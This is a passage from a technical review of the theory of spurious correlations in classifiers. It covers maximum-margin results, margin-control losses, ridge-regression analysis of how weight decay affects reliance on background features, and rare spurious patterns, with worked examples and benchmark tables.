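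The spurious feature gives the smaller norm. If 30 of the 100 examples belonged to the minority, its total would rise to $1 + 30 \times 0.4 = 13$, and the core feature would give the smaller norm instead.

This compares two pure strategies, but the minimum-norm solution can mix them. If the core feature's errors are spread evenly over majority and minority, the smallest-norm mixture for 10 minority examples has a weight of about 0.60 on the spurious feature and 0.28 on the core feature, with a squared norm of about 3.5. The noise contributes almost nothing on a new example, so the prediction follows the feature with the larger weight, and the classifier gets every new minority example wrong. With 30 minority examples the weights become about 0.26 and 0.49, and the prediction follows the core feature. Mixing lowers the norm in both cases but does not change which feature determines the prediction.

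The example also shows why subsampling, which discards majority examples until the groups are equal, can work where reweighting does not. With 10 majority and 10 minority examples, the spurious strategy still needs a squared norm of 5. The core feature is now wrong on only about 4 examples, so the squared norm needed to use it falls to 2.6.

### The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues

Two propositions extend this comparison to random data. Proposition 1 states that some separator (a classifier with a margin of at least 1 on every training example) ignores the core feature and has

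$$\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. The proof constructs one. The spurious feature has so little variance that its values stay within 0.2 of $\pm 1$, so a weight of 1.3125 is enough for the whole majority. For each minority example the noise then has to contribute about 2.6 to the margin, which adds about $6.8/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm.

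By Proposition 2, every separator that ignores the spurious feature has

$$\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

This bound grows with the size $n$ of the whole training set because the core feature is noisy in every group. If $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, the core feature has the wrong sign for about 16% of examples, and no weight on it, however large, can fit those examples.

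Theorem 1 covers all separators, including mixtures. It requires

- a majority share of at least $1 - 1/2001$, or 2,000 majority examples for each minority example
- at least 100 minority examples
- $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$, a noisy core feature
- $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le 1/(16 \ln(100\, n_{\text{maj}}))$, a clean spurious feature
- $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, so that memorising the majority would cost far more than a weight on the spurious feature.

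Under these conditions, for all sufficiently large $N$ and with high probability, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error (1 minus worst-group accuracy) of at least 2/3, which is worse than random guessing.

The proof uses the norm of the separator from Proposition 1 as an upper bound on the minimum norm. Under this bound, the minimum-norm solution can memorise at most one in 200 majority examples. A separator that made little use of the spurious feature would have to memorise a much larger share, so the minimum-norm solution must rely on that feature heavily enough to fail on minority examples.

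In the theorem's other half, a classifier trained with reweighting but without noise features ($N = 0$) has a worst-group error below 1/4. It has only two weights and cannot memorise, so it cannot reach zero loss and the reweighting stays effective. Once each group has the same total weight, the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Sagawa and colleagues proved this half only for a majority share of exactly $1 - 1/2001$, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 = 0$ and group sizes that tend to infinity.

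The theorem's conditions are far more extreme than any of the benchmarks. The smallest training set that meets them has 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples, whereas about one in 20 Waterbirds images belongs to a minority group. The theorem therefore proves that a preference for small norms can cause the failure, but not that it does so on Waterbirds.

A simulation by Sagawa and colleagues used milder settings. They generated 3,000 training examples, 90% in the majority groups, with 100 core and 100 spurious coordinates. Each core coordinate had a variance of 100, and each spurious one had a variance of 1. They passed the inputs through a layer of fixed random ReLU units and trained a reweighted logistic regression on the outputs, with almost no penalty. The number of random units set the model's size.

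The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. Worst-group error levelled off at around 55% for very large models, although their average error was lower. Large models did well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups, despite fitting both perfectly in training.

Three changes to the data support the memorisation account. Larger models no longer had a higher worst-group error when the spurious coordinates contained only noise, or when the majority and minority groups were equally large. With varying levels of noise in the spurious coordinates, large models did worse than small ones only if those coordinates were at least as informative as the core ones.

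With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the large reweighted models no longer fitted every training example and had a lower worst-group error, though a small model was still the best. At $\lambda = 10$, the large models had a lower worst-group error than the small ones. Without reweighting, a strong penalty left worst-group error as high as before or raised it.

### Geometric skew when the core feature is perfect

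Sagawa and colleagues assumed that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. In Waterbirds, however, a classifier that recognised birds perfectly would have nothing to memorise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why training still fails in such cases.

Their simplest dataset makes the puzzle clear. The core feature equals the label $y$, and the spurious feature is $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise. A weight $w_c$ on the core feature and $w_s$ on the spurious one must satisfy

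$$w_c + B w_s \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_c - B w_s \ge 1.$$

Together these require $w_c \ge 1 + B|w_s|$, so the smallest-norm solution has $w_s = 0$. The maximum-margin classifier does not use the spurious feature, even if $p$ is 0.99.

Nagarajan and colleagues traced the difference between this dataset and real images to what they call a geometric skew. They fitted maximum-margin classifiers to random ReLU features of handwritten digits and found that the norm needed to separate the classes grew with the number of training examples. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples, but they observed the growth and did not prove it. Separating a small minority group then takes a much smaller norm than separating the whole training set. The smallest-norm classifier therefore uses the spurious feature for the majority and a low-norm combination of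 core features for the minority.

An example with two numbers per image reproduces this. Suppose the bird signal is clear ($\pm 1$) in most pictures and faint ($\pm 0.2$) in a few, and the background is $\pm 1$. The majority group includes some faint birds, while the minority group contains only clear ones. A classifier that uses the bird alone needs a weight of 5 to give the faint birds a margin of 1, so its squared norm is 25. The minimum-norm solution has a weight of 1.67 on the bird and 0.67 on the background, with a squared norm of 3.2. It fits all the training pictures, but it misclassifies a new faint bird on the wrong background, where the margin is $0.33 - 0.67 = -0.33$.

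Their theorem covers a class of tasks that they designed to be easy. The core features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and test data. The spurious feature takes two values, is independent of the core features given the label, and enters the input as a separate coordinate. Let $r$ be the smallest norm that fits the minority with core features alone, divided by the smallest norm that fits all the data that way. For a spurious feature of $\pm 1$, the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

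$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

At $r = 0.01$ the spurious weight is at least 0.8. If the spurious feature matched an example's label, reversing it therefore lowers that example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example near the usual margin of 1. At $r = 0.9$ the weight is at most 0.11. The bounds are informative only towards these extremes. For $r$ between 1/4 and 1/2, they allow anything from no reliance on the spurious feature to heavy reliance.

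Reweighting cannot remove a geometric skew, because it leaves every training example where it is.

### Statistical skew and slow convergence

Even without a geometric skew, gradient descent stopped after a finite time may still rely on the spurious feature. In the four-point dataset, let $a$ be the core feature's contribution to the margin and $b$ the spurious feature's contribution, which is positive on majority examples and negative on minority ones. With the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss for large margins, the average loss is

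$$p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}.$$

For any fixed $a$, this loss is lowest at $b = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.5 for $p = 0.95$. Gradient descent moves $b$ towards that value and leaves it there, while $a$ keeps growing roughly as $\ln t$. The ratio $b/a$ therefore falls to zero, as the maximum-margin result requires, but only at the rate $1/\ln t$. Halving the ratio requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

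Nagarajan and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form for all their easy tasks without a geometric skew. Both bounds are zero at $p = 0.5$ and increase with $p$. They call this effect a statistical skew because it depends on how often each combination of features occurs.

They isolated it in neural networks by duplicating images. The control set contained two versions of each image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with the opposite feature. In the experimental set, they repeated the matching versions until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the experimental set were still more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature than those trained on the control set. This held for a fully connected network on digits and for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on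 CIFAR-10.

Repeating an example has the same effect on the loss as giving it more weight, so reweighting can remove a statistical skew. Reweighting can therefore help over ordinary training times, even when it would make no difference in the infinite-time limit.

### Why maximum margin can prefer a shortcut

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the four-point dataset. Each input consists of the spurious feature $\pm B$, a perfect core feature $\pm 1$ and $d-2$ independent noise coordinates with variance 1.

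The noise coordinates bring memorisation back. Each noise vector has a squared length of about $d$, so memorising a minority example against the spurious feature costs about $4/d$. A weight of $1/B$ on the spurious feature fits the majority. With $k$ minority examples the squared norm is roughly

$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d},$$

compared with 1 for the perfect core feature. At $B = 10$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 50$, the spurious strategy costs about 0.03.

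Puli and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, for $n > N_0$ training examples,

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \quad d \ge C_1 k \ln(3n), \quad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

imply $B w_s > w_c$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$. The spurious feature then contributes more to the score than the core feature, and accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. This is a stronger conclusion than a positive $w_s$, which Puli and colleagues show can coexist with perfect test accuracy.

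The theorem does not require overparameterisation. If the minority is small enough, the theorem can hold with fewer weights than training examples, because the classifier needs only enough noise coordinates to memorise the minority.

In an experiment with $B = 10$ and 300 input coordinates, a linear classifier fitted all 1,000 training examples, 90% of which were in the majority. On test data with only 10% majority examples, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training set. With about 100 minority examples, the experiment has too few noise coordinates to meet the theorem's conditions, so it is separate evidence that the failure also occurs when those conditions don't hold.

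An L2 penalty did not solve the problem when Puli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 800 coordinates and weight decay in AdamW. The best setting they report, a strength of $10^{-8}$, brought test accuracy to about 50%. Weaker decay made no difference, and stronger decay gave lower accuracy than no decay. Their explanation is that, under a fixed limit on the norm, a classifier reaches a lower loss through the large spurious feature than through the small core feature.

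When the penalty is very strong, the weights are close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost linear, so the solution points along the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training examples. In this average the core coordinate is 1 and the spurious coordinate is $(2p-1)B$. Since the spurious input is also $B$ times as large as the core input, the spurious feature contributes $(2p-1)B^2$ times as much to the score as the core feature. For $p = 0.9$ and $B = 10$ this factor is 80. With reweighting, the majority and minority contributions to the spurious coordinate cancel, so that coordinate of the average is zero.

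The same strong penalty can therefore increase reliance on the spurious feature under ERM and remove that reliance under reweighting. This fits the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, in which strong penalties helped only the reweighted models. However, the theory describes the two extremes of $\lambda$ and gives little information about the values in between.

### Margin control

Puli and colleagues proposed aiming for equal margins instead of wide ones. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas one that relies on the spurious feature tends to give the majority larger margins than the minority. They proved that, in their model, if $d < n$, any classifier with exactly equal margins on all training examples uses only the core feature. This is because, with more examples than weights, the random noise coordinates cannot cancel the differences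 in margin created by a weight on the spurious feature.

Their margin-control losses fall as the margin grows, up to a threshold, and then rise. They tested four versions:

- Spectral decoupling, an earlier method, adds $\lambda f(x)^2$ to the logistic loss, where $f(x)$ is the network's output score.
- Marg-log adds $\lambda \ln(1 + f(x)^2)$.
- σ-damp shrinks the score before calculating the loss, and shrinks large scores more.
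- σ-stitch uses the ordinary loss up to a chosen margin and its mirror image beyond.

The first two resemble an L2 penalty but act on outputs instead of weights. This difference matters if the spurious feature is large, because a small weight is then enough to produce a large score. A penalty on weights therefore hardly discourages reliance on the feature, but a penalty on scores does.

Puli and colleagues tested the losses on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. They compared the losses with ERM and with Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, two methods that train one network to guess the groups and a second to correct for them. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

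| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 |

Margin control improved on ERM on every dataset, but on CivilComments it was no better than Just Train Twice. Each figure is an average over only two runs, and the ERM result on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Puli and colleagues chose the settings for these results using group labels in the validation data. When they used class labels alone, ERM fell to 57.5% on CelebA, while the four margin-control losses scored between 70.3% and 76.7%.

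They tuned weight decay for every method, so the comparison shows that margin control has a benefit beyond that of weight decay, but it does not establish that equal margins are the reason. The networks were overparameterised, so many classifiers have equal margins, including some that use the spurious feature.

Puli and colleagues also suggest that weight decay can have a similar effect to margin control. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In the best run, which had large values of both, the majority and minority groups had similar losses of about 0.4. Puli and colleagues attribute this similarity to unstable training that kept the margins from growing. Learning rate and weight decay changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

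### Proofs for non-linear networks

The theorems about which feature a classifier uses all concern linear classifiers. Convergence to the maximum margin has been proved somewhat more broadly. Soudry and colleagues extended it to training a single layer of a deep network in a restricted setting, and Nacson and colleagues extended it to linear networks of any depth, which have no non-linear units. For non-linear deep networks, *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) cites work by Lyu and Li (2019) and others showing that SGD tends towards solutions that locally maximise the margin when the network uses normalisation such as batch normalisation. The margin may have many local maxima, and these results do not show which of them use the core feature.

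The evidence that non-linear networks fail in the same way is experimental. Puli and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 examples from their model. It fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 40,000 passes through the data, while training with margin-control losses gave 100%. Nagarajan and colleagues added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, with the colour matching the class only in training, and a ResNet lost at least 10 points of accuracy on shifted test images. They attribute the drop to a geometric skew because they found that the ResNet needs larger norms to fit more of the data, but they offer this explanation as an intuition, not a theorem.

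The linear theory applies directly to the final layer of a deep network if the feature extractor stays fixed and its features separate the training data. Fitting that layer is then ordinary logistic regression, and the solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier on those features as the penalty vanishes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula for the worst-group error of such a layer. The error rises as the layer's weights align more with the average difference in features between backgrounds within a class, and falls as they align more with the average difference between classes on the same background. Both differences depend on the feature extractor, and the linear theorems don't cover how weight decay changes it during training.

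## Theory of ridge regression: how reliance on the spurious feature changes with the penalty

Maximum-margin theory applies to penalties close to zero, not to the strengths engineers use. Ridge regression combines a squared loss with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, and its solution has a closed form for every $\lambda$. Bombari and Mondelli used ridge regression to calculate how a linear model's reliance on the spurious feature changes as $\lambda$ grows.

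### The data model and the measure of reliance

The core part $c$ and the spurious part $s$ of an input $x = [c, s]$ have $d$ coordinates each. Inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_{cc} & \Sigma_{cs} \\ \Sigma_{sc} & \Sigma_{ss} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal blocks hold the correlation between the two parts. $\Sigma$ is invertible, so no part of the background is an exact linear function of the bird. The label is a number, $y = c\cdot w_c^* + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The true weights are therefore $w^* = (w_c^*, 0)$, and they have length 1. Ridge regression on $n$ examples minimises

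$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

To measure reliance, Bombari and Mondelli exchange the core part of an input. They keep $s$, replace $c$ with an independent draw $\tilde c$, and compare the model's output with the original label:

$$\mathcal C(w) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f([\tilde c, s]),\, y\big).$$

For example, the test would replace a boat on blue water with a truck and check whether the output still covaries with the label "boat". The truck carries no information about the old label, so any covariance must come from the background. In a linear model, this covariance is $\mathcal C = w_s^\top \Sigma_{sc}\, w_c^*$.

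If outputs and labels have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error on data with independent core and spurious parts is at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-\mathcal C^2}$. This bound grows as $\mathcal C$ increases from 0, and is about 0.27 at $\mathcal C = 0.5$. It holds because the squares of the output's correlations with the old and the new object's labels sum to at most 1, so the two correlations cannot both be high. The error can still be large when $\mathcal C$ is zero, since this is only a lower bound.

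### Reliance without a penalty and with one

If the data matrix $X$, with one row per example, has full column rank, which requires $n \ge 2d$, the unpenalised solution is

$$\hat w = w^* + (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \epsilon.$$

The first term gives the background no weight, and the second averages to zero over the label noise, so the expected $\mathcal C$ is exactly zero no matter how strongly the background correlates with the bird. When $n$ grows faster than $d$, $\mathcal C$ itself is at most of order $\log d/\sqrt d$ with high probability.

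With $\lambda > 0$ this decomposition no longer holds. Theorem 1 shows that, for $n$ proportional to $d$, $\mathcal C$ stays close to

$$\mathcal C^\Sigma(\lambda) = w^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1} P_s\, \Sigma\, w^*,$$

where $P_s$ keeps the spurious coordinates and sets the core ones to zero. The effective penalty $\tau$ is the unique positive solution of

$$1 - \frac{\lambda}{\tau} = \frac1n \mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big).$$

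The probability of a deviation of $t$ or more is at most $K d\, e^{-dt^4/K}$ for some constant $K$ and any $t$ below 1/2.

In effect, the learned weights scatter around $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma w^*$, the ridge solution for unlimited data and a penalty of $\tau$. A finite sample acts like an extra penalty, so $\tau$ exceeds $\lambda$. With more examples than weights ($n > 2d$), $\tau$ is at most $\lambda/(1-2d/n)$, so it goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. This bound is $2\lambda$ when there are twice as many examples as weights. With fewer examples than weights, $\tau$ stays positive even as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

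### A worked case with two features

The following numbers are worked arithmetic from the formula. Let the core and spurious features each have variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, with true weights $(1, 0)$. Then

$$w_c = \frac{1-\rho^2+\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{\rho\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\rho^2}.$$

The last column of the table applies to classification. It gives the share of inputs whose output has the wrong sign when the two features are independent and the correct answer is the sign of the core feature.

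| $\tau$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio (spurious/core) | $\mathcal C$ | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 14.8% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 16.9% |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 20.9% |

As the penalty grows, the spurious weight rises at first because splitting weight between correlated features gives similar outputs with a smaller norm. On an input where both features are equal, the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ give the same output, but their squared norms are 1 and 0.5. The spurious weight peaks at $\tau = \sqrt{1-\rho^2} = 0.6$ and then falls, because a strong penalty shrinks both weights.

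The ratio of the spurious feature's weight to the other feature's weight, $\rho\tau/(1-\rho^2+\tau)$, rises towards 0.8 as $\tau$ grows. This is because the weights become proportional to $\Sigma w^* = (1, 0.8)$, the covariances of the features with the label. The strongly penalised logistic classifier has the same kind of limit.

Rescaling both weights changes no decision, so only their ratio matters for a classifier. To flip the answer, the background feature has to oppose the bird feature and be almost six times as large at $\tau = 0.1$, but only 1.3 times as large at $\tau = 10$. Between $\tau = 0.6$ and $\tau = 10$, $\mathcal C$ falls by almost three quarters while the share of wrong signs rises from 14.8% to 20.9%. A small $\mathcal C$ under a strong penalty therefore does not show that a classifier has stopped using the background.

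### Three upper bounds, and what makes a spurious feature easy

To see which properties of the data matter, Bombari and Mondelli bound $\mathcal C^\Sigma$ using the Schur complement

$$S = \Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cs},$$

which is the covariance that remains in the background once the bird is known. In the two-feature case it is $1-\rho^2 = 0.36$. With $e_{\min}$ and $e_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a matrix, $|\mathcal C^\Sigma|$ is at most each of these:

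- $\|\Sigma_{sc}\|$, the largest factor by which this block can stretch a vector. Without correlation there is nothing spurious to learn.
- $e_{\max}(\Sigma)^2/\tau$, which goes to zero under a strong penalty because all outputs shrink.
- $\displaystyle \tau\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y)-\sigma^2}\;\frac{e_{\max}(\Sigma_{ss}) - e_{\min}(S)}{e_{\min}(S)\sqrt{e_{\min}(\Sigma_{cc})}}$, which goes to zero under a weak penalty if $n > 2d$.

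In the two-feature case the bounds are 0.8, $3.24/\tau$ and $1.78\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the smallest bound is 0.18, fairly close to the true value of 0.11. At the peak the smallest is 0.8, four times the true value, so the bounds are much tighter for small and large $\tau$ than near the peak.

In the bound for weak penalties, a feature is simple if $e_{\max}(\Sigma_{ss})$ is large. This is the case for a background that looks much the same across images, such as blue water, because most of its variance lies in a few directions. To test the effect of simplicity, Bombari and Mondelli took 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks and whitened the backgrounds to different degrees, which spreads the variance more evenly over directions. They trained a regression model at $\lambda = 1$ each time. $\mathcal C$ rose and the in-distribution test loss fell as the background's variance became more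 concentrated.

### The penalty that in-distribution data favour

The loss fell in that experiment because the background does help on data of the same kind. The same trade-off appears when $\lambda$ changes. For the in-distribution squared error, Bombari and Mondelli derive the approximation

$$\mathcal L^\Sigma(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2 + \tau^2\,\big\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma^{1/2}w^*\big\|^2}{1 - \frac1n\mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-2}\Sigma^2\big)}.$$

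A larger $\tau$ raises the numerator, which contains the systematic error from shrinking the weights. It also brings the denominator closer to 1 and so reduces the error from noisy estimates. Proposition 5.3 combines this with the formula for $\mathcal C$:

- If $2d < n$, the loss falls as $\lambda$ leaves zero, and it rises for all $\lambda$ above some value $\lambda_{\mathcal L}$.
- If also $\Sigma_{cc} = I$, then $\mathcal C^\Sigma$ is never negative and rises with $\lambda$ up to at least some value $\lambda_{\mathcal C}$.
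- $\lambda_{\mathcal C} \ge \lambda_{\mathcal L}$ if, in addition,

$$\frac{2d}{n} \le \frac{e_{\min}(\Sigma)}{4}\min\left(1,\; \frac{2\,e_{\max}(\Sigma)/\sigma^2}{\big(e_{\max}(\Sigma)/e_{\min}(\Sigma)+1\big)^2}\right).$$

Under all these conditions, $\mathcal C$ is positive and still increasing with $\lambda$ at the value of $\lambda$ that minimises in-distribution loss. Tuning the penalty on in-distribution validation data therefore produces a model that relies to some extent on the background.

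Suppose the input consists of $d$ independent copies of the two-feature pair, with five examples per weight and a noise variance of 1, equal to the signal variance. The formula then gives a loss of 1.25 without a penalty and a minimum loss of 1.16 at $\lambda = 0.2$, where $\tau$ is about 0.23. At this minimum, the core weight is 0.68 times its true value and the spurious weight is 0.31 times the core weight.

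The inequality above would require about 560 examples per weight, far more than this case has. The best $\tau$ is still well below 0.6, the value at which $\mathcal C$ peaks, so the inequality is sufficient but not necessary. This is reassuring for the standard image sets that Bombari and Mondelli mention, since MNIST (handwritten digits) has only roughly 30 examples per input coordinate and CIFAR-10 roughly 17.

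Their two experiments show the same pattern. One used synthetic Gaussian data, and the other used a two-class Color-MNIST of zeros and ones, in which each digit usually appears in its own colour, red or blue. Around $\lambda = 0.1$, the test loss was falling in both experiments while $\mathcal C$ was rising. $\mathcal C$ peaked near $\lambda = 1$ on the Gaussian data and near $\lambda = 10$ on Color-MNIST.

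### Wide models have a built-in penalty

A two-layer ReLU network trained on Color-MNIST and on the boats and trucks data behaved like ridge regression when the penalty was strong. But near $\lambda = 0$ its $\mathcal C$ remained substantial, whereas linear regression with enough data has an expected $\mathcal C$ of zero.

Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a random-features model, $f(x) = \phi(Vx)\cdot\theta$, with fixed random weights $V$, a non-linear activation function $\phi$ and $p$ trained output weights $\theta$. Split $\phi$ into a linear part of strength $\mu_1$ and a remainder of strength $\tilde\mu$ (its first Hermite coefficient, and the root of the summed squares of the higher ones). If $\Phi$ is the matrix of random features for all training examples, then for large $p$

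$$\frac{\Phi\Phi^\top}{p} \approx \mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^\top}{2d} + \tilde\mu^2 I.$$

The non-linear remainder adds a constant to the diagonal, exactly as a ridge penalty does. Theorem 2 states that the model's prediction on a new input approaches that of linear ridge regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{p\,\mu_1^2}\,\lambda.$$

This value is positive even at $\lambda = 0$, so a wide model relies on the spurious feature without any weight decay. An explicit penalty can only increase this value. The theorem covers individual predictions, including those on shifted inputs. Earlier results matched only training and test error, which would not have been enough to carry $\mathcal C$ over from one model to the other.

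In a test with $d = 400$ and $n = 2{,}000$, a tanh activation gave $\tilde\lambda \approx 0.05$ and a clearly positive $\mathcal C$ at $\lambda = 0$. An almost linear activation gave $\tilde\lambda \approx 0.005$ and a $\mathcal C$ close to zero.

The theorem requires $p$ to grow faster than $n\log^4 n$ and the activation to be an odd function. ReLU is not odd, and training also changes the first layer of a real network, so the theorem matches the two-layer network only qualitatively.

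### The best penalty when the test data shift

With limited data, the best penalty for shifted data can be positive, even though reliance rises from zero with $\lambda$. In the example with $d$ pairs, suppose there are five examples per weight and the two features are independent in the test data. By the same asymptotic theory, the squared error falls from about 1.7 without a penalty to 1.3 at $\lambda = 0.2$, although $\mathcal C$ rises from 0 to 0.17. Least squares estimates the split of weight between two correlated features poorly. These random errors have little effect while the features move together, but they increase the test error substantially once the features separate. The penalty helps because it reduces them by more than the systematic error it adds.

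Here $\lambda = 0.2$ is the best value both with and without the shift. This follows a rule that *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) attributes to Dobriban and Wager (2018). When the target has no preferred direction, the best $\lambda$ is the number of weights per example divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. That value goes to zero as $n$ grows.

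Patil and colleagues asked when the best penalty is positive and when it is negative. A negative $\lambda$ enlarges the weights, which can help if the data already impose too much implicit penalty. They distinguish covariate shift, where only the inputs change, from regression shift, where the rule relating inputs to labels changes.

| Shift | More examples than weights | More weights than examples |
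|---|---|---|
| None | positive | negative if the true weights align with high-variance directions |
| Covariate | positive | positive if the test features are uncorrelated with equal variance; negative if the training features are, and the true weights align with high-variance test directions |
| Regression | positive or negative, depending on alignment | negative under an alignment condition |

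In the model of Bombari and Mondelli, breaking the link between bird and background is a covariate shift, so the best penalty for squared error on the shifted data is positive when there are more examples than weights. If the inputs capture the bird only imperfectly, the best linear predictor on the training data also puts weight on the background, and its weights change once the correlation breaks. The regression rule then shifts too, and the sign of the best penalty no longer follows from the covariate row alone.

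In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) proved that in random-features models of infinite width, the best penalty does not depend on the shift. It can be negative when label noise is low, because the non-linear features already act as a penalty. They also proved that error under shift never increases as an overparameterised model gets wider. This seems to contradict the finding of Sagawa and colleagues that larger models do worse on minority groups, but Tripuraneni and colleagues draw the true weights at random with equal variance in every direction, so every feature is relevant to the label and none is spurious.

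### A spurious pattern in very few examples

In Waterbirds almost every training image supports the shortcut. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) instead added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in a corner, to only a handful of training images from one class. Their spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of that class by more than 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes.

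Adding a pattern of strong random noise to one to three images among at least 50,000 was enough to raise the score markedly on MNIST, Fashion (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In photographs with natural contexts, such as autumn scenery, ten examples had a significant effect in five of nine trials.

A well-chosen strength of weight decay lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on test images that contained the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues averaged these results over training sets with 1 to 100 altered images and over five random seeds. No strength of weight decay removed the effect completely. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training step, did not help without lowering accuracy, so not every form of regularisation has the same benefit.

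Their linear model shows when to expect this. The core feature has a different mean in each class and variance $v_c$ within a class. The pattern $p$ appears in a fraction $\gamma$ of one class, on top of noise with variance $\sigma_s^2$. For squared loss with penalty $\lambda$, the equations for the optimum give the ratio of spurious to core coefficient as

$$\frac{b}{a} = \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{v_c + \lambda}{v_s + \lambda}, \qquad v_s = \sigma_s^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}(1-\gamma)\|p\|^2.$$

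Here $v_s$ is the average variance of the spurious feature within a class. The penalty adds the same amount to both variances, so it lowers the ratio if the core feature is noisier and raises it if the spurious feature is noisier.

One of the paper's numerical illustrations uses $\|p\|^2 = 5$, $\sigma_s^2 = 0.1$ and $v_c = 0.5$. With these values and the pattern appearing in 1% of the class, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 reduces the ratio from 0.020 to 0.007. With a cleaner core feature ($v_c = 0.05$), the same increase in $\lambda$ raises the ratio from 0.002 to 0.005.

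Yang and colleagues offer the intuition that an L2 penalty suppresses features that appear in only a few examples. This favours the core feature when the spurious pattern is rare. In Waterbirds, however, the rare examples are those where the background doesn't match the type of bird, so the same effect can work against the core feature.

### How the two theories fit together

As the penalty approaches zero, the ridge and maximum-margin theories appear to conflict. Ridge regression with enough data has zero expected reliance on the background, whereas the maximum-margin classifier can do worse than chance on minority groups. The two theories' assumptions differ in three ways.

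| | Ridge theory of Bombari and Mondelli | Maximum-margin theory of Sagawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | more examples than weights, or a very wide model with a built-in penalty | enough noise inputs to memorise every example |
| Noise | in the label; the model sees the core feature exactly | in the core feature |
| Loss | squared | logistic, with $\lambda$ going to zero |

To separate these differences, apply squared loss to the earlier 100-example case, where the spurious feature is wrong on 10 examples, the core feature on 20, and each noise vector has a squared length of 10. If the two features leave a residual $r_i$ on example $i$, that example's noise vector absorbs the part of it that minimises loss and penalty together. Working this out leaves ridge regression on the two features alone, with a penalty of

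$$\frac{10}{100} + \lambda = 0.1 + \lambda.$$

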